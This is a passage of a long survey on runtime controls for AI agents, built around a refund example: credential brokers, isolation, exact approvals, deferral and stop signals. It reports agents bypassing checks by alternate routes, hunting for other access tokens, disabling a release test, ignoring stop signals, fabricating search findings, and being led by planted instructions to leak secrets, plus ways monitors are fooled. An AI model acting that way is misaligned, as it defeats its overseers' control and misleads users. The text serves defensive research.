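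The researchers drew up the list of paths in a discussion with two language models, GLM-5.3 and ChatGPT 6.1-Sol, in which each side proposed paths and reviewed the others' proposals. This is a reasonable method, but agreement among them does not show that the list is complete. The list also leaves out people at a console. The general finding that a control checks only what passes through it is the best-supported result, and the count of five paths is more provisional.

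### Which routes agents take

Replaying a script can show which routes a control covers, but not how often agents take the uncovered ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Yu's remark about coverage, examined this in Claude Code's auto mode, where a language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic exempts read-only tools and file edits inside the project folder from this review. It exempts the edits so that routine changes don't have to wait, and because developers can inspect them afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

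Ji and colleagues gave the agent 128 vaguely or precisely worded maintenance requests, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting outdated files. Each request came with some targets the user had authorised and similar ones the agent had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 93 (37%) were file edits on the exempt route, and 51 of those edits were unsafe by the study's standard. All 51 went through because the reviewing model never evaluated them. The exemption is based on the assumption that project files are things like source code, but in these tests some of the files were operational records, and editing the record had the same effect as giving the command.

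The reviewing model also let through 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that it did evaluate, or 70%. Anthropic reports a miss rate of 17%, based on 52 cases from its employees' real sessions. The two rates are hard to compare because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

The 37% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The study covered one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and four invented kinds of task, and the test environment replaced the usual commands with stand-ins. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the file directly, so the share depends on how often expected commands were missing. It is much more certain that the route exists, because Anthropic documents it. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) still describes file operations inside the working folder as skipping the reviewing model. More people now depend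 on this design because auto mode has become the default on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* defends the change by reporting that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested.

### Coverage and meaning

Moving every check into the kernel would cover more routes, but each check would have much less information. Suppose the agent requests a refund of 800 euros. A control in the harness receives the tool name, the order number, the amount and the conversation so far, which is enough to apply the 500-euro limit. A control in the kernel receives only a record that a process opened a connection to an address. Toyoda and colleagues note that such records carry no message content, do not identify the tool or the session, and arrive mixed with records from unrelated programs. The kernel control could block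 the connection, but it couldn't apply the 500-euro limit.

Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents. About 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or style of communication. Enforcing another 38% would require knowing what was in a file, and ActPlane does not inspect file contents. A control like ActPlane could enforce the remaining 45% from events in the kernel, including 16% that depend on a combination of events. These percentages are approximate because language models assigned the labels and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements. A company's refund rules would probably divide differently.

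Of the rules that concern system actions or file contents, 74% refer to things like "the full test suite", which somebody has to translate into a particular command before a kernel can test for it. Zheng and colleagues have the agent do this because it has already read the project. Rules from a higher authority load first, and the agent can't weaken them. Once a rule names a particular command, however, it may not cover a different program with the same effect. The kernel control therefore also has the problem of alternate paths, although it can still detect the other program's file writes and network connections.

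A check close to the effect has one advantage in accuracy. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares the information available to a guard on tool calls with the information available to a sandbox, which limits the files and connections a running program can use. If the agent asks to write to a file, the guard receives the name the agent gave, while the sandbox acts on the file that the name actually leads to. For an outgoing message, however, the guard can read the text, while the sandbox has only the destination.

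Even a check close to the model can judge an action only by the information its designers give it. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the reviewing model, so that neither the agent nor planted text can influence it to approve an action. As a result, if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is also why the reviewing model tended to flag sweeping operations but approve precise ones aimed at the wrong target. It would need ownership records to recognise a wrong target.

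Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, such as one in the harness and one in the kernel. That seems right, but the connection between the layers can become an alternate path. In experiments by Singh and Srinivasa, a coding agent worked in a sandbox without network access. Some of its legitimate tasks required it to upload a report, and some of the documents it read contained planted instructions to send a secret as well. With the sandbox alone, the researchers observed no harm from the attacks, but only 6 of 8 harmless runs succeeded in the first set of tasks and 12 of 24 in a larger one. They then added a component outside the sandbox that delivered any request the guard had approved. This let the agent upload reports again, but it also let the agent send out secrets, because the guard's rule covered a message's destination but not its contents.

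In a further version, a test for copied lines of secret text allowed all the legitimate uploads but still missed two attacks in the larger set that sent only part of a line. The study used a single model and tasks that the researchers wrote, so the counts don't predict how often such leaks happen elsewhere. But they do show that a route opened for good reasons needs its own check on everything the rule covers.

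### Accidental, careless and deliberate use

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, makes an honest mistake, follows instructions an attacker has planted in material it reads, or pursues a goal of its own. These reasons suggest three ways an agent might come to use an alternate path.

Use is accidental if the agent takes the unguarded route only because it is the most convenient one. Ji and colleagues put the file edits in their study in this group and describe them as "not adversarial exploitation". Use is careless if the agent has met a limit, or has good reason to ask, and continues anyway. One example is the agent that looked for other access tokens after a login error. Another from Anthropic's incident log is an agent that retried a software release with a preliminary test switched off after the release had failed that test. In both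 cases the agent was still working on the user's task. Use is deliberate if the agent picks the route because it avoids the check, whether an attacker's text or the agent's own goal prompted the choice.

A company can estimate the risk of accidental use fairly well from past logs, since an agent that has issued vouchers in 2% of complaints will probably go on doing so. Logs are much less useful for estimating deliberate use, because an agent looking for a way round the check may find a route that nobody has used for years. The experiments here don't provide that estimate either, because Toyoda and colleagues replayed fixed actions, the agents in the study by Ji and colleagues had no reason to evade anything, and Singh and Srinivasa did not let their attacks adapt to the defences. When Anthropic described auto mode, it wrote that it did not at that time see agents pursuing their own goals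 in practice. OpenAI has since disclosed incidents in which its agents got past network restrictions.

It is rarely possible to tell from a single logged action which kind of use it was, because the tool call can be identical in all three. The preceding steps are more informative. An agent that issues an 800-euro voucher just after the check blocked an 800-euro refund had already encountered the limit, while one that began with the voucher may never have come across it. The company loses 800 euros either way, which is why Anthropic's answer to all four causes is to block the action.

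## Closing the alternate paths and testing that they are closed

Taking away something that many routes to a refund need is more reliable than blocking the routes one by one. To block them individually, the company would have to know all of them, and the next voucher tool would add another. A refund requires a credential (a password, key or token that shows the payment system who is asking), a payment system that accepts the request, and a connection between the two. The company can restrict all of these, but it then has to test whether the restrictions work.

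### The agent holds no payment credential

Suppose the company removes the payment credential from the agent, the harness and the machines they run on, and gives it only to the check. The payment system will then reject calls from any script the agent writes. It will also reject calls from a program that keeps running after its tool call ends, and from a job scheduled for midnight, provided the scheduler has no payment credential of its own. The company can therefore block these routes without having to find them in advance.

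*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) implements this arrangement for agents that change cloud infrastructure, such as firewall rules. The agent sends each proposed change to an admission service, which signs a certificate if it approves. The agent then sends the certificate to the broker, the only component on that path that can obtain credentials for making changes. The broker verifies the certificate, obtains a temporary credential limited to that change, and makes the change. In the refund case, the admission service would look up the identity and approval records for the 800 euros, and the broker would make the payment. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the broker added a median of 137 milliseconds per change, a delay that would hardly matter for a refund.

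This method assumes that the agent can't find another credential that works. Anthropic's agent that searched the machine for access tokens shows why a company can't take that for granted. Temporary credentials reduce the harm from a leak but don't remove it, because a leaked credential could still work, within its limits, until it expires. The broker's credentials last 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, but AWS issues none that last less than 15 minutes. Agents also can't make changes while the broker is down. Giving only one component the payment credential doesn't restrict vouchers if the voucher tool has its own credential.

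### The payment system rejects everyone else

A credential is exclusive only if the payment system accepts no other. He and Yu therefore require the target system to reject changes from agents, developers' workstations and ordinary service accounts. On AWS, organisation-wide rules deny high-risk changes unless the request comes from the broker or a session the broker opened. On Kubernetes, the agents' accounts can read and propose but cannot create, update or delete anything protected. If the refund company's payment system likewise rejects every large refund that doesn't come from the check, an accountant's stolen password no longer helps the agent, and an employee at the console can't issue the refund as a favour.

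Sometimes the target system's own access rules can't express the condition. For example, a bank may let a company restrict a key to refunds, but not to 800 euros for one particular order. In that case, the broker uses a proxy under its control to compare the full request with the certificate before forwarding it. If neither the target system nor such a proxy can enforce a limit, He and Yu have the broker refuse to issue the credential. They also keep emergency accounts for human operators, separate from the path agents use. Those accounts can still produce the effect, so the company has to keep them away from agents and record each use.

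The payment system can require proof of approval and verify it, rather than relying on who is calling. The proof must be something the agent can't produce. Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, describes a prototype that doesn't meet this requirement. An issuer signs a pass for one exact action, and a local gate marks the pass as used and writes a receipt. A separate service performs the action after checking that the receipt is marked "execute" and matches the pass. But the service doesn't check the gate's database or require the gate's signature, so anyone who holds the service's access token could forge a receipt. Wang concludes that the prototype does not provide complete mediation against a hostile token holder. A deployment would have to either keep the token in a trusted component that agents can't get around or have the service verify the gate's decision itself, neither of which the prototype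 does.

### Isolation with one way out

The company can also run the agent inside an isolation boundary, such as a virtual machine, whose only outgoing connection leads to the check. An accountant's password is then useless to the agent, because it can't reach the payment system to log in. Isolation also blocks routes that need no company credential, such as a public web form for claiming compensation.

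The method assumes that the boundary covers every channel, including shared folders and helper programs on the same machine, and that the component on the other side forwards only what the check has approved. The second assumption did not hold in the experiments by Singh and Srinivasa, where a component that let a sandboxed agent upload reports also let it send out secrets. Agents usually need some outside access, and each exception to the boundary needs its own check.

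Isolation also doesn't control what other systems do with the agent's output. Suppose the agent may write comments on support tickets, and an older program issues a refund whenever a comment contains a certain phrase. The agent can then trigger a refund without connecting to anything forbidden. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats such text as untrusted again whenever another agent, bot or tool that can cause effects reads it. That helps only if the older program's refunds also go through a check.

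### Limits for delegated agents

If the refund agent hands a task to a second agent that has no payment credential either, the second agent's refunds have to go through the same check. The company still has to make sure that the second agent doesn't receive wider limits. Wang describes the intended narrowing with sets of actions. Let $R$ be the actions that a task requests, $G$ those that the company's policy grants, and $E_t$ those still available at time $t$:

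$$E_t \subseteq G \subseteq R$$

In Wang's example, a task's request covers refunds of up to 100 for an order, and the policy grants up to 60. By the same logic, a second agent's grant should be a subset of the first agent's. Wang's gate compares an action only with the signed grant, not with the original request, so whoever issues the grant is responsible for narrowing it correctly.

Giving each delegated agent a subset of permissions does not enforce a limit on their combined use. If two agents each receive a copy of a 500-euro allowance, each can stay within its limit while together they pay out 1,000. Wang points out that single-use passes have the same problem, because two separate databases can each accept a copy of the same pass. The remedy is to keep one shared record of what agents have used. When the same pass was used in eight simultaneous attempts against one database, the gate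 admitted exactly one. The prototype's database, SQLite, can coordinate only programs on the same computer, so a company with check servers in several regions would need another way to coordinate them.

### Why an approval has to name the exact payment

Suppose a manager approves a refund of 800 euros at 10:00, and the record contains only "refund approved for this order". At 10:05 someone who has broken into the customer's account changes the bank details. At 10:10 the agent requests the payment, the check finds the approval, and the money goes to the intruder. An approval this vague would also cover a refund of 1,200 euros, or a second refund next week.

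The approval should therefore specify the order, the amount, the receiving account and how long it is valid, and it should work only once. If it names only the customer, and the payment system looks up the account when it pays, the request will still match the approval even if the account has changed since. Santos-Grueiro's design avoids this by tying an approval to what the target system will do given its current records, rather than to the wording of the request.

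Even an exact approval can become outdated. If another agent refunds 300 euros for the same order at 10:07, the request for 800 still matches what the manager approved, but the customer will now receive 1,100. To catch this, the check has to compare the order's current state with its state at the time of approval. He and Yu call such a change drift, and their broker tests for it along with seven other conditions. The broker acts only if all eight hold. For the refund they would mean the following:

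| Condition | Meaning for the refund |
|---|---|
| Signature | The admission service signed this approval |
| Match | The order, amount and account are the approved ones |
| Validity period | The approval has not expired |
| Policy version | The refund rules are still the same version |
| Revocation | Nobody has revoked approvals since the signing |
| Drift | The order's records have not changed beyond a set tolerance |
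| Single use | Nobody has used this approval before |
| Enforceable limits | The payment system or a proxy can enforce every limit in the approval |

The broker checks for revoked approvals only every five seconds, so a revoked approval can still work briefly. In tests, it took up to 5.2 seconds for the broker to reject everything it should. Revocation uses a single global counter, so revoking one approval also cancels every other unused one. The drift test can also miss a recent change if the target system's records lag behind. Wang's gate is weaker on this point because it compares the pass with a stored copy of the relevant facts, which the prototype doesn't keep up to date.

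Exact approval also blocks some legitimate work. In Wang's refund example, a pass for a refund of 40 doesn't cover a refund of 30, so the agent has to ask again even though the smaller refund is less risky. With zero tolerance for drift, He and Yu's broker rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload, some of them because of harmless changes such as an edited description. After a crash, the broker treats an approval as used unless it can establish that no change was attempted. This seems right for refunds, since asking the manager again does less harm than paying 800 euros twice.

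### Who may fill in each part of the request

Santos-Grueiro's design, Context-to-Execution Integrity, also checks where each part of a request came from. The refund agent needs the customer's ticket to find the order number, but the same ticket may falsely claim a manager's approval. The design therefore lets trusted code take a value from untrusted text, validate it and release it for one named field. An order number from the ticket can fill the order field, but the approval field accepts only a reference to a real approval record, so the word "approved" in the ticket can't fill it.

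The check then works through the request in a fixed order. It puts the action into a standard form and tests each field's source. It confirms that someone has authorised the exact effect, and that the action is allowed at this time and for this number of uses. It combines these details into a manifest, a record whose digital fingerprint changes if any detail changes. Finally, it uses up the permission for that manifest and runs the action. If the agent edits a payment amount after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment fails.

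In 192 test cases, checking only whether the request was well formed let an unauthorised action through every time, while the full design let none through. In a benchmark of 400 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call reaching execution, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169 tasks, 73 failed because the software could not parse the model's output, 61 because the effect had no authorisation, and 35 because the agent carried out an authorised action but didn't solve the task.

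The absence of unauthorised actions applies only to routes that go through the check, and it depends on people writing the policies correctly. Santos-Grueiro's first policies, which covered 24 kinds of endpoint such as file writes and network calls, had 18 faults, nine of them severe. One type of fault was accepting an approval written in ordinary language. A company that writes its own policies should expect similar mistakes.

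In the same experiments, the models chose an unauthorised option in 196 of the 300 test cases that offered one. A prompt that explained the rule cut this to 67.

### Trying to get around the check

To test whether a check can be bypassed, an evaluation has to attempt the forbidden effect by routes that avoid the check. Many published evaluations don't do this. He and Yu ran nine kinds of attack and fault against their broker, 1,000 cases each, including forged, altered and reused certificates, and the broker rejected all of them. This is good evidence that the broker decides correctly. But every attack went through the broker, so the results don't show whether the cloud service would have rejected an agent's direct call.

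Wang sets out what a company should do before it claims that a check is enforced. For the refund rule, the procedure would be roughly this:

1. List every way to give a customer money or something worth money, including vouchers, retries, scheduled jobs, scripts, delegated agents and the administrator console.
2. Attempt an unapproved 800-euro refund by each route, from the agent's own environment and with the credentials the agent really has. An engineer's laptop may have different permissions and a different network connection.
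3. Switch the check off and try again, including with a valid approval. Nothing should go through.
4. Repeat all of this whenever someone adds a tool, changes a permission or updates the harness.

The third step can expose a fault that doesn't show while the check is running. Some software retries a failed request by another route, and if that route has no check, the system fails open. Wang warns about this kind of fallback hidden in ordinary retry logic. The company should also confirm that an approved refund goes through when the check is on, because a broken payment system would pass the other tests. It can send the test payments to its own account.

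Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, carried out an unusually thorough audit of this kind. Their system, SpecHarness, turns an agent's task instructions into requirements and decides, independently of the agent, whether each one has been met. The researchers wanted to claim that for some actions no route avoids the system. They call an action $a$ closed if every available route $\pi$ that would produce an equivalent effect is either under the system's control or blocked:

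$$\mathrm{Closed}(a) \iff \forall \pi : \; \pi \sim a \implies \mathrm{Governed}(\pi, a) \vee \mathrm{Denied}(\pi)$$

To find out which actions qualified, the researchers mapped the tools, programs and file stores within the agent's reach and ran 1,628 test cases. They found 11 bypasses. Four went through programs the agent started, three exploited path handling, two used an alternate path and two used a fallback. The 880 cases that tried direct access, malformed requests, or outdated or misapplied tokens produced none, so testing only these more obvious attacks would have missed every bypass.

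All 11 bypasses were on routes or parts of the system that the researchers then left out of their claim. Excluding them is honest, but the remaining claim covers only 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements in their coding and document tasks, or 44%. For the other 140, SpecHarness inspects the result after the action and decides whether to accept it. This works for a file that the company can discard from an isolated workspace, but not for a refund that the bank has already sent. The claim also excludes channels that nobody declared and effects that the system can't observe.

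The last step of the procedure matters because harmless-looking changes can have surprising effects. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give an example that is easy to adapt to refunds. An agent has one permission to pay order B once and another to pay order A once. Someone widens the first permission to cover either order. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so the agent can now pay A twice. If it pays A first and then tries to pay B, the second payment fails because the first used up the widened permission.

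The researchers built a tool that certifies when a policy change preserves every previously permitted sequence of actions. Of 51 changes they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the other 30. But a certified change can still permit new sequences. In their report-sending example, raising the limit on messages preserved every existing workflow but also let the agent send the report twice. After a change, the company therefore has to test both that permitted refunds still work and that forbidden ones still fail.

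### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can cover every possible sequence of requests, including those that no one thought to test. The monitor in Agenra, the system by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, has a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. One of the paper's theorems states that every protected call uses up a one-time approval for exactly that operation and those arguments, and that no approval leads to more than one call, even if the tool fails. This holds whatever the agent requests and in whatever order.

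However, the theorem assumes complete mediation, as does the guarantee in *Stop Means Stop*. The proof by He and Yu makes the same assumption more explicitly. Its first case is an agent that calls the cloud service directly, which the proof rules out by assuming that the service rejects such calls.

Besides the unverified Python code around the core, the Agenra researchers list other things that their guarantees take on trust:

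- the Lean compiler and the software that runs the compiled core
- the tools, which must do only what their declarations state
- the people or programs that issue approvals, classify data and scan results

The paper states that none of its evidence verifies the complete integration. Some of these gaps are easy to create by mistake. In one experiment, the researchers registered a tool with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. In the refund case, someone might register a tool as "update order" without mentioning that it also pays the customer. The core would correctly apply the rule for updates, and the money would still go out.

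Agenra also separates the agent from the monitor using a Python feature that, as the researchers acknowledge, does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own code in the same process might therefore bypass the core even though the theorems still hold. A company that wants to rely on the proof should run the agent outside that process.

### What signed records leave out

A company can also keep evidence of each decision. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents AgentBound, a check that combines the agent's access rights, its owner's rules and the target site's description of the action. AgentBound applies the strictest verdict, so a manager's approval can satisfy the owner's rule but can't extend the agent's access. For each decision, it produces a receipt that records the action, the exact versions of the rules and the outcome.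 Both the agent and AgentBound sign the receipt. An auditor can later rerun the decision from the same rules and see whether the outcome is the same.

Receipts of this kind are much better evidence than an ordinary log, because altering one invalidates its signatures. They can show that a manager's approval was required for a particular refund, and under which version of the policy. But AgentBound creates a receipt only when it evaluates an action. A refund that goes to the bank by another route leaves no receipt, so even a complete set of valid receipts can't show whether the agent also paid customers that way. Kaul and colleagues call their check non-bypassable, but one of their stated assumptions is that every evaluation happens before the action goes out.

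To find payments that bypassed the check, the company has to start from records that the check did not create. It can take every refund above 500 euros from the bank statement and look for the matching receipt. If the bank made 214 such payments in a month and the company has receipts for only 212, two payments bypassed the check, and the bank's reference numbers will help trace them. The bank statement doesn't list vouchers, so the company has to do the same with the records of the shop that accepts them.

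## The possible responses to an unmet condition

Once every large refund goes through the check, the company must decide what to do with those that fail. Refunds fail for different reasons, so the simplest response, blocking them all, may not suit every case. The order may belong to someone else, in which case nobody should pay. The agent may have asked for more than it can pay by itself. The customer may not have proved her identity yet, but could do so in five minutes. Or the refund may depend on a judgement that the company reserves for a manager.

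### Four responses and their causes

Refusal is a final decision that the action will not happen, which the system reports to whoever asked for it. Constraint permits a smaller or safer version. Deferral holds the action until a missing condition or missing evidence arrives. Escalation passes the decision to a person or body with more authority or knowledge. For an 800-euro refund, they might work like this:

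| | Refusal | Constraint | Deferral | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The order belongs to someone else | The amount is over the agent's limit | Proof of identity is missing | Only a manager may waive the return deadline |
| Payment | Never happens | 500 euros go out | Waits for the proof | Waits for the manager |
| What the customer learns | The company will not pay, and how she can object | 500 euros are on the way, and the other 300 need approval | Which proof to send, and by when | A manager is deciding, and when to expect an answer |
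| What the company records | The broken rule and the facts behind it | Both amounts and the limit | The request, the missing proof and the deadline | The question, who decided, and the answer |
| What lets the work resume | A new request with different facts | Approval for the other 300 euros | A record from the identity service | The manager's decision |

After a deferral or an escalation, the check should run again before any money moves, because the order may have changed in the meantime.

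A request can fail several conditions at once. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an order of priority for agents that change engineering designs. If reliable evidence confirms that a rule is broken, the system refuses the action, even if other facts are still missing. If no violation is confirmed but a required fact is unknown, the system holds the action. Under this order, the refund company would refuse to refund someone else's order without first asking the customer for a copy of her passport.

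Constraint is available less often than it may seem. Unlike a refund, an email usually isn't useful in part. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a check for tool calls and a separate program that looks for a permitted version of a blocked call. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its 100 units, the program can reduce a request for 70 to 40, if the task allows a smaller amount. They ran the program on 1,613 recorded denials from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Only 252 of these came from the values in the call, the kind of fault an edit can fix, and the program found a permitted version for 88. In 64 of the 88, the change was to send a refund to the order's original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, so the study doesn't show whether customers would have accepted them.

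### The six interventions of the Five-Plane architecture

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* divides the possibilities differently, into six interventions:

- *Pause* suspends the agent until a condition resolves.
- *Escalate* sends the decision to a higher authority and waits for the answer.
- *Narrow* lets the agent continue with fewer permissions.
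- *Modify* rewrites the action before it runs.
- *Defer* holds the action until a condition is true or a deadline passes.
- *Rollback* returns the agent to an earlier point and tries to undo the effects of the steps since then.

Narrow and modify are both forms of constraint. With modify, the system gives the agent the rewritten action as if it were the original. This is harmless in the paper's example, where the system replaces a customer's ID number with a code. But if the system cuts a refund from 800 to 500 euros, the agent needs to know so that it can explain the change to the customer.

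Pause and defer handle timeouts differently. A paused agent resumes when the condition resolves or when an optional time limit runs out, although a later check can still stop it. When a deferral reaches its deadline, the system evaluates the action again and may choose another response. Defer is safer for a mandatory condition such as identity verification, because a pause can time out and let the agent resume before the condition is met.

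Refusal should be a separate outcome, although the paper leaves it off the list and treats an ordinary denial as a pause that never ends. Such a pause blocks the payment just as well, but a customer who is told only that her request is on hold may wait for weeks, and she has no decision to object to.

Rollback applies after an effect has occurred, so it cannot replace the other responses. It also needs a way to reverse each step, which some steps don't have. The paper therefore classifies actions by whether they can be reversed, and requires explicit authorisation for those that can't, such as sending an email. It argues that the six interventions cover every decision such a system needs, but offers no formal proof or test on a complete system.

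### Holding an action while the agent works on

Deferral usually means the agent waits. In *Kairos*, the agent continues working while a monitor holds the doubtful action, and the agent's next actions can help settle the decision.

The paper's example is a coding agent that follows an online guide to set up a project. One step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent commits changes. Legitimate guides also install hooks, so a monitor that must decide immediately will either break legitimate setups or let some malicious hooks in. Kairos holds the installation and lets the agent continue on a copy of the files that includes the hook. When the agent commits its changes, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The monitor blocks that request and discards the hook, which never reached the real project.

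The agent runs in a virtual machine, and the monitor sits outside it. The monitor refuses any effect that a rule forbids. Otherwise, it releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It defers all other effects to a second decision-maker, which can be a language model or a person, to release or refuse later. The second decision-maker receives the user's task, the steps so far and the origin of each value. It cannot override a rule that forbids an effect, and the monitor treats a failed or unreadable answer from the language model as a refusal.

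Not every effect can wait:

- The monitor can hold changes to files by applying them to a copy.
- It can hold an outgoing request if the agent doesn't need the real answer, and give the agent a stand-in result.
- It has to decide immediately on a request whose answer the agent needs, such as fetching a web page.

A refund could fall into the second group. The agent would receive a stand-in confirmation while the payment waited. If it then tried to email the customer that the money was on its way, the monitor would have to settle the payment first, because the email depends on a confirmation that may be false. The prototype must also settle held effects when the task ends or when another effect needs holding, so it isn't suited to keeping a refund open for two days while a customer looks for her passport. A language model's opinion also shouldn't replace the identity record. The company would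 have to write a rule that forbids payment without the record.

Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in material the agent reads. GPT-4.1 served as both the agent and the second decision-maker. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it, a difference too small to count as an improvement. When the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks, and attack success stayed about the same.

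In the runs without attacks, the policy released 83% of effects immediately, and the second decision-maker released all but one of the rest. Refusing the effects that the policy didn't release immediately, about one in six, was enough to halve the number of completed tasks, presumably because one failed step often makes the whole task fail.

The results are less favourable on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of them with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, compared with 62% for those that continued past two or more. In a third benchmark, where the attacker rewrote its instructions to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. All three benchmarks simulate their tools, so the tests covered the decision process but not the virtual machine.

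Kairos guarantees that no effect becomes final before the monitor releases it, even if the agent is hostile. This assumes that the agent has no unmonitored channel to the outside, that the host computer and monitor are trustworthy, and that the company providing the model does not work with the attacker. Even when these assumptions hold, the monitor can release the wrong effects. It recognises values by matching text, so an agent can defeat the match by deliberately encoding a secret. The second decision-maker also reads untrusted material, which can mislead it. The rewritten attacks that succeeded were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the language model treated the attacker's text in that document as the user's wishes.

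### What agents do after a refusal

An agent that learns only that a call did not run will often try the same call again. Sankar and colleagues compared such bare denials with denials that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. With bare denials, one of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions. Across all five models, the fuller denials reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719.

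In the study, a recovery meant that the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. This happened for 34 of 620 denied actions (5.5%) when the agent was given no reason for the denial, and for 48 of 526 (9.1%) when it was given one. Many of the denied actions should never have gone ahead, so the low rates are not necessarily a failure. Task completion rose from 68.9% to 70.9% with reasons, which may be chance. Larger models might make better use of the reasons, but the study didn't test that.

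Some agents proceed without the information that a tool declined to give them. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) describes a test in which the relevant articles were removed from a search index and the search tool reported that it had found nothing reliable. The correct response was to say that the answer was unknown. Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 83.7% of cases on average, compared with 24.4% when the tool returned irrelevant passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did it in only 3.2%. They usually answered from memory, and were correct without any supporting passage in 39% of cases. Search-R1, a model trained to search, almost never said that it didn't know. In 72% of its wrong answers after the tool reported finding nothing reliable, its reasoning included a finding that it had never received.

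The wording of the tool's message also mattered. The three models that generally complied admitted ignorance in 79.5% of cases when the message was a bare code, 83.7% when it was a short explanation, and 92.5% when it was an explanation that suggested searching differently or answering "unknown". A warning placed above the usual irrelevant passages had little effect. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 admitted ignorance more often with an instruction in the system prompt than with the tool's message, but still in only 17.3% of cases.

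Answering a trivia question from memory may be harmless. It would be more serious if the identity service returned no record and the refund agent told the customer that she had passed the identity check. The payment system would still block the refund, but it doesn't check what the agent tells customers, so she would still get a false answer.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested stop signals that agents were free to ignore. In one experiment, a server displayed a notice at login asking automated agents to leave. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left in all 20 of their trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. In an earlier, smaller test, GPT-4o continued in four of five trials when told in its prompt that the owner had authorised the work. Continuing may be correct if the claim is true, but an attacker could make the same claim.

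Stopping an agent in the middle of a task was harder. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. Their responses never mentioned the signal when it appeared in the output of a command. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, their responses acknowledged it every time, but the models still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the signal was in the command output.

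Munirathinam then had the harness end the run as soon as the signal appeared. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, which follows from the design, since the agent gets no further turn. The same models stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120 runs (23%). Most of these models are old, and newer ones may stop more often, but the models differ enough that a company shouldn't rely on a model stopping by itself to prevent a payment.

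### Leaving no half-finished work

Suppose a refund takes three steps: the agent cancels the order, tells the warehouse to keep the parcel, and pays the customer. If the check refuses the payment after the first two steps, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Both completed steps were permitted, but together they leave her worse off than a completed refund or no refund would have.

The simplest remedy is to test the conditions for all three steps before the first one runs. If that isn't possible, the system can hold the steps and release or discard them together, or it can reverse the completed ones. Reversal is the weakest option because the warehouse may already have sold the goods to someone else.

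The agent also has to know what did not happen. When Kairos discards a held effect, it can restore the files but can't erase the agent's memory of a successful result. It therefore tells the agent which effects it withheld and that the rest of the task continues. Without that notice, the agent might close the complaint as paid.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a step took effect, for example because the connection failed during a payment. Sankar and colleagues' system records a reservation before a tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, the system keeps the reservation and doesn't retry automatically. The company should report such a payment as uncertain, because calling it refused might lead someone to pay it again by hand.

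An abrupt stop can leave work unfinished. Munirathinam's standard for stop signals allows an agent to complete the minimal step needed to leave its work in a safe state. A harness that ends the run immediately prevents this, so if the refund company uses one, it needs another program or a member of staff to finish or reverse whatever the agent left open.

### How much of the reason to give

*KAIJU* (2026) argues that a model told why it was refused can rephrase commands, try other tools and gradually map the limits of the policy. In its design, the model plans all the steps in advance, and if the check blocks one, the model learns only that the step failed, not why.

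Other designs give the agent feedback and let it try again. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), when the guard flags an agent's call, the agent must either decline and explain why or propose a new call, which the guard checks again. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) adds a limit on retries. When the agent reaches the limit, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

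How much a reason reveals depends on the rule. Telling the agent that refunds above 500 euros need approval reveals little, since the agent could find the limit anyway by trying 800, 700, 600 and 500. Capping the number of attempts protects such a rule better than withholding the reason. If the limit applies to the customer's total refunds, knowing it also doesn't help the agent evade it by splitting a refund in two. A fraud detection rule, however, may stop working once people know which pattern triggers it.

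The experiments don't establish how much explaining denials helps attackers. In a separate security benchmark, Sankar and colleagues gave agents a reason for every denial, and the success rate of direct attacks still fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, they didn't test denials without reasons in that benchmark, and the policy blocked nearly all changes to records, including legitimate ones.

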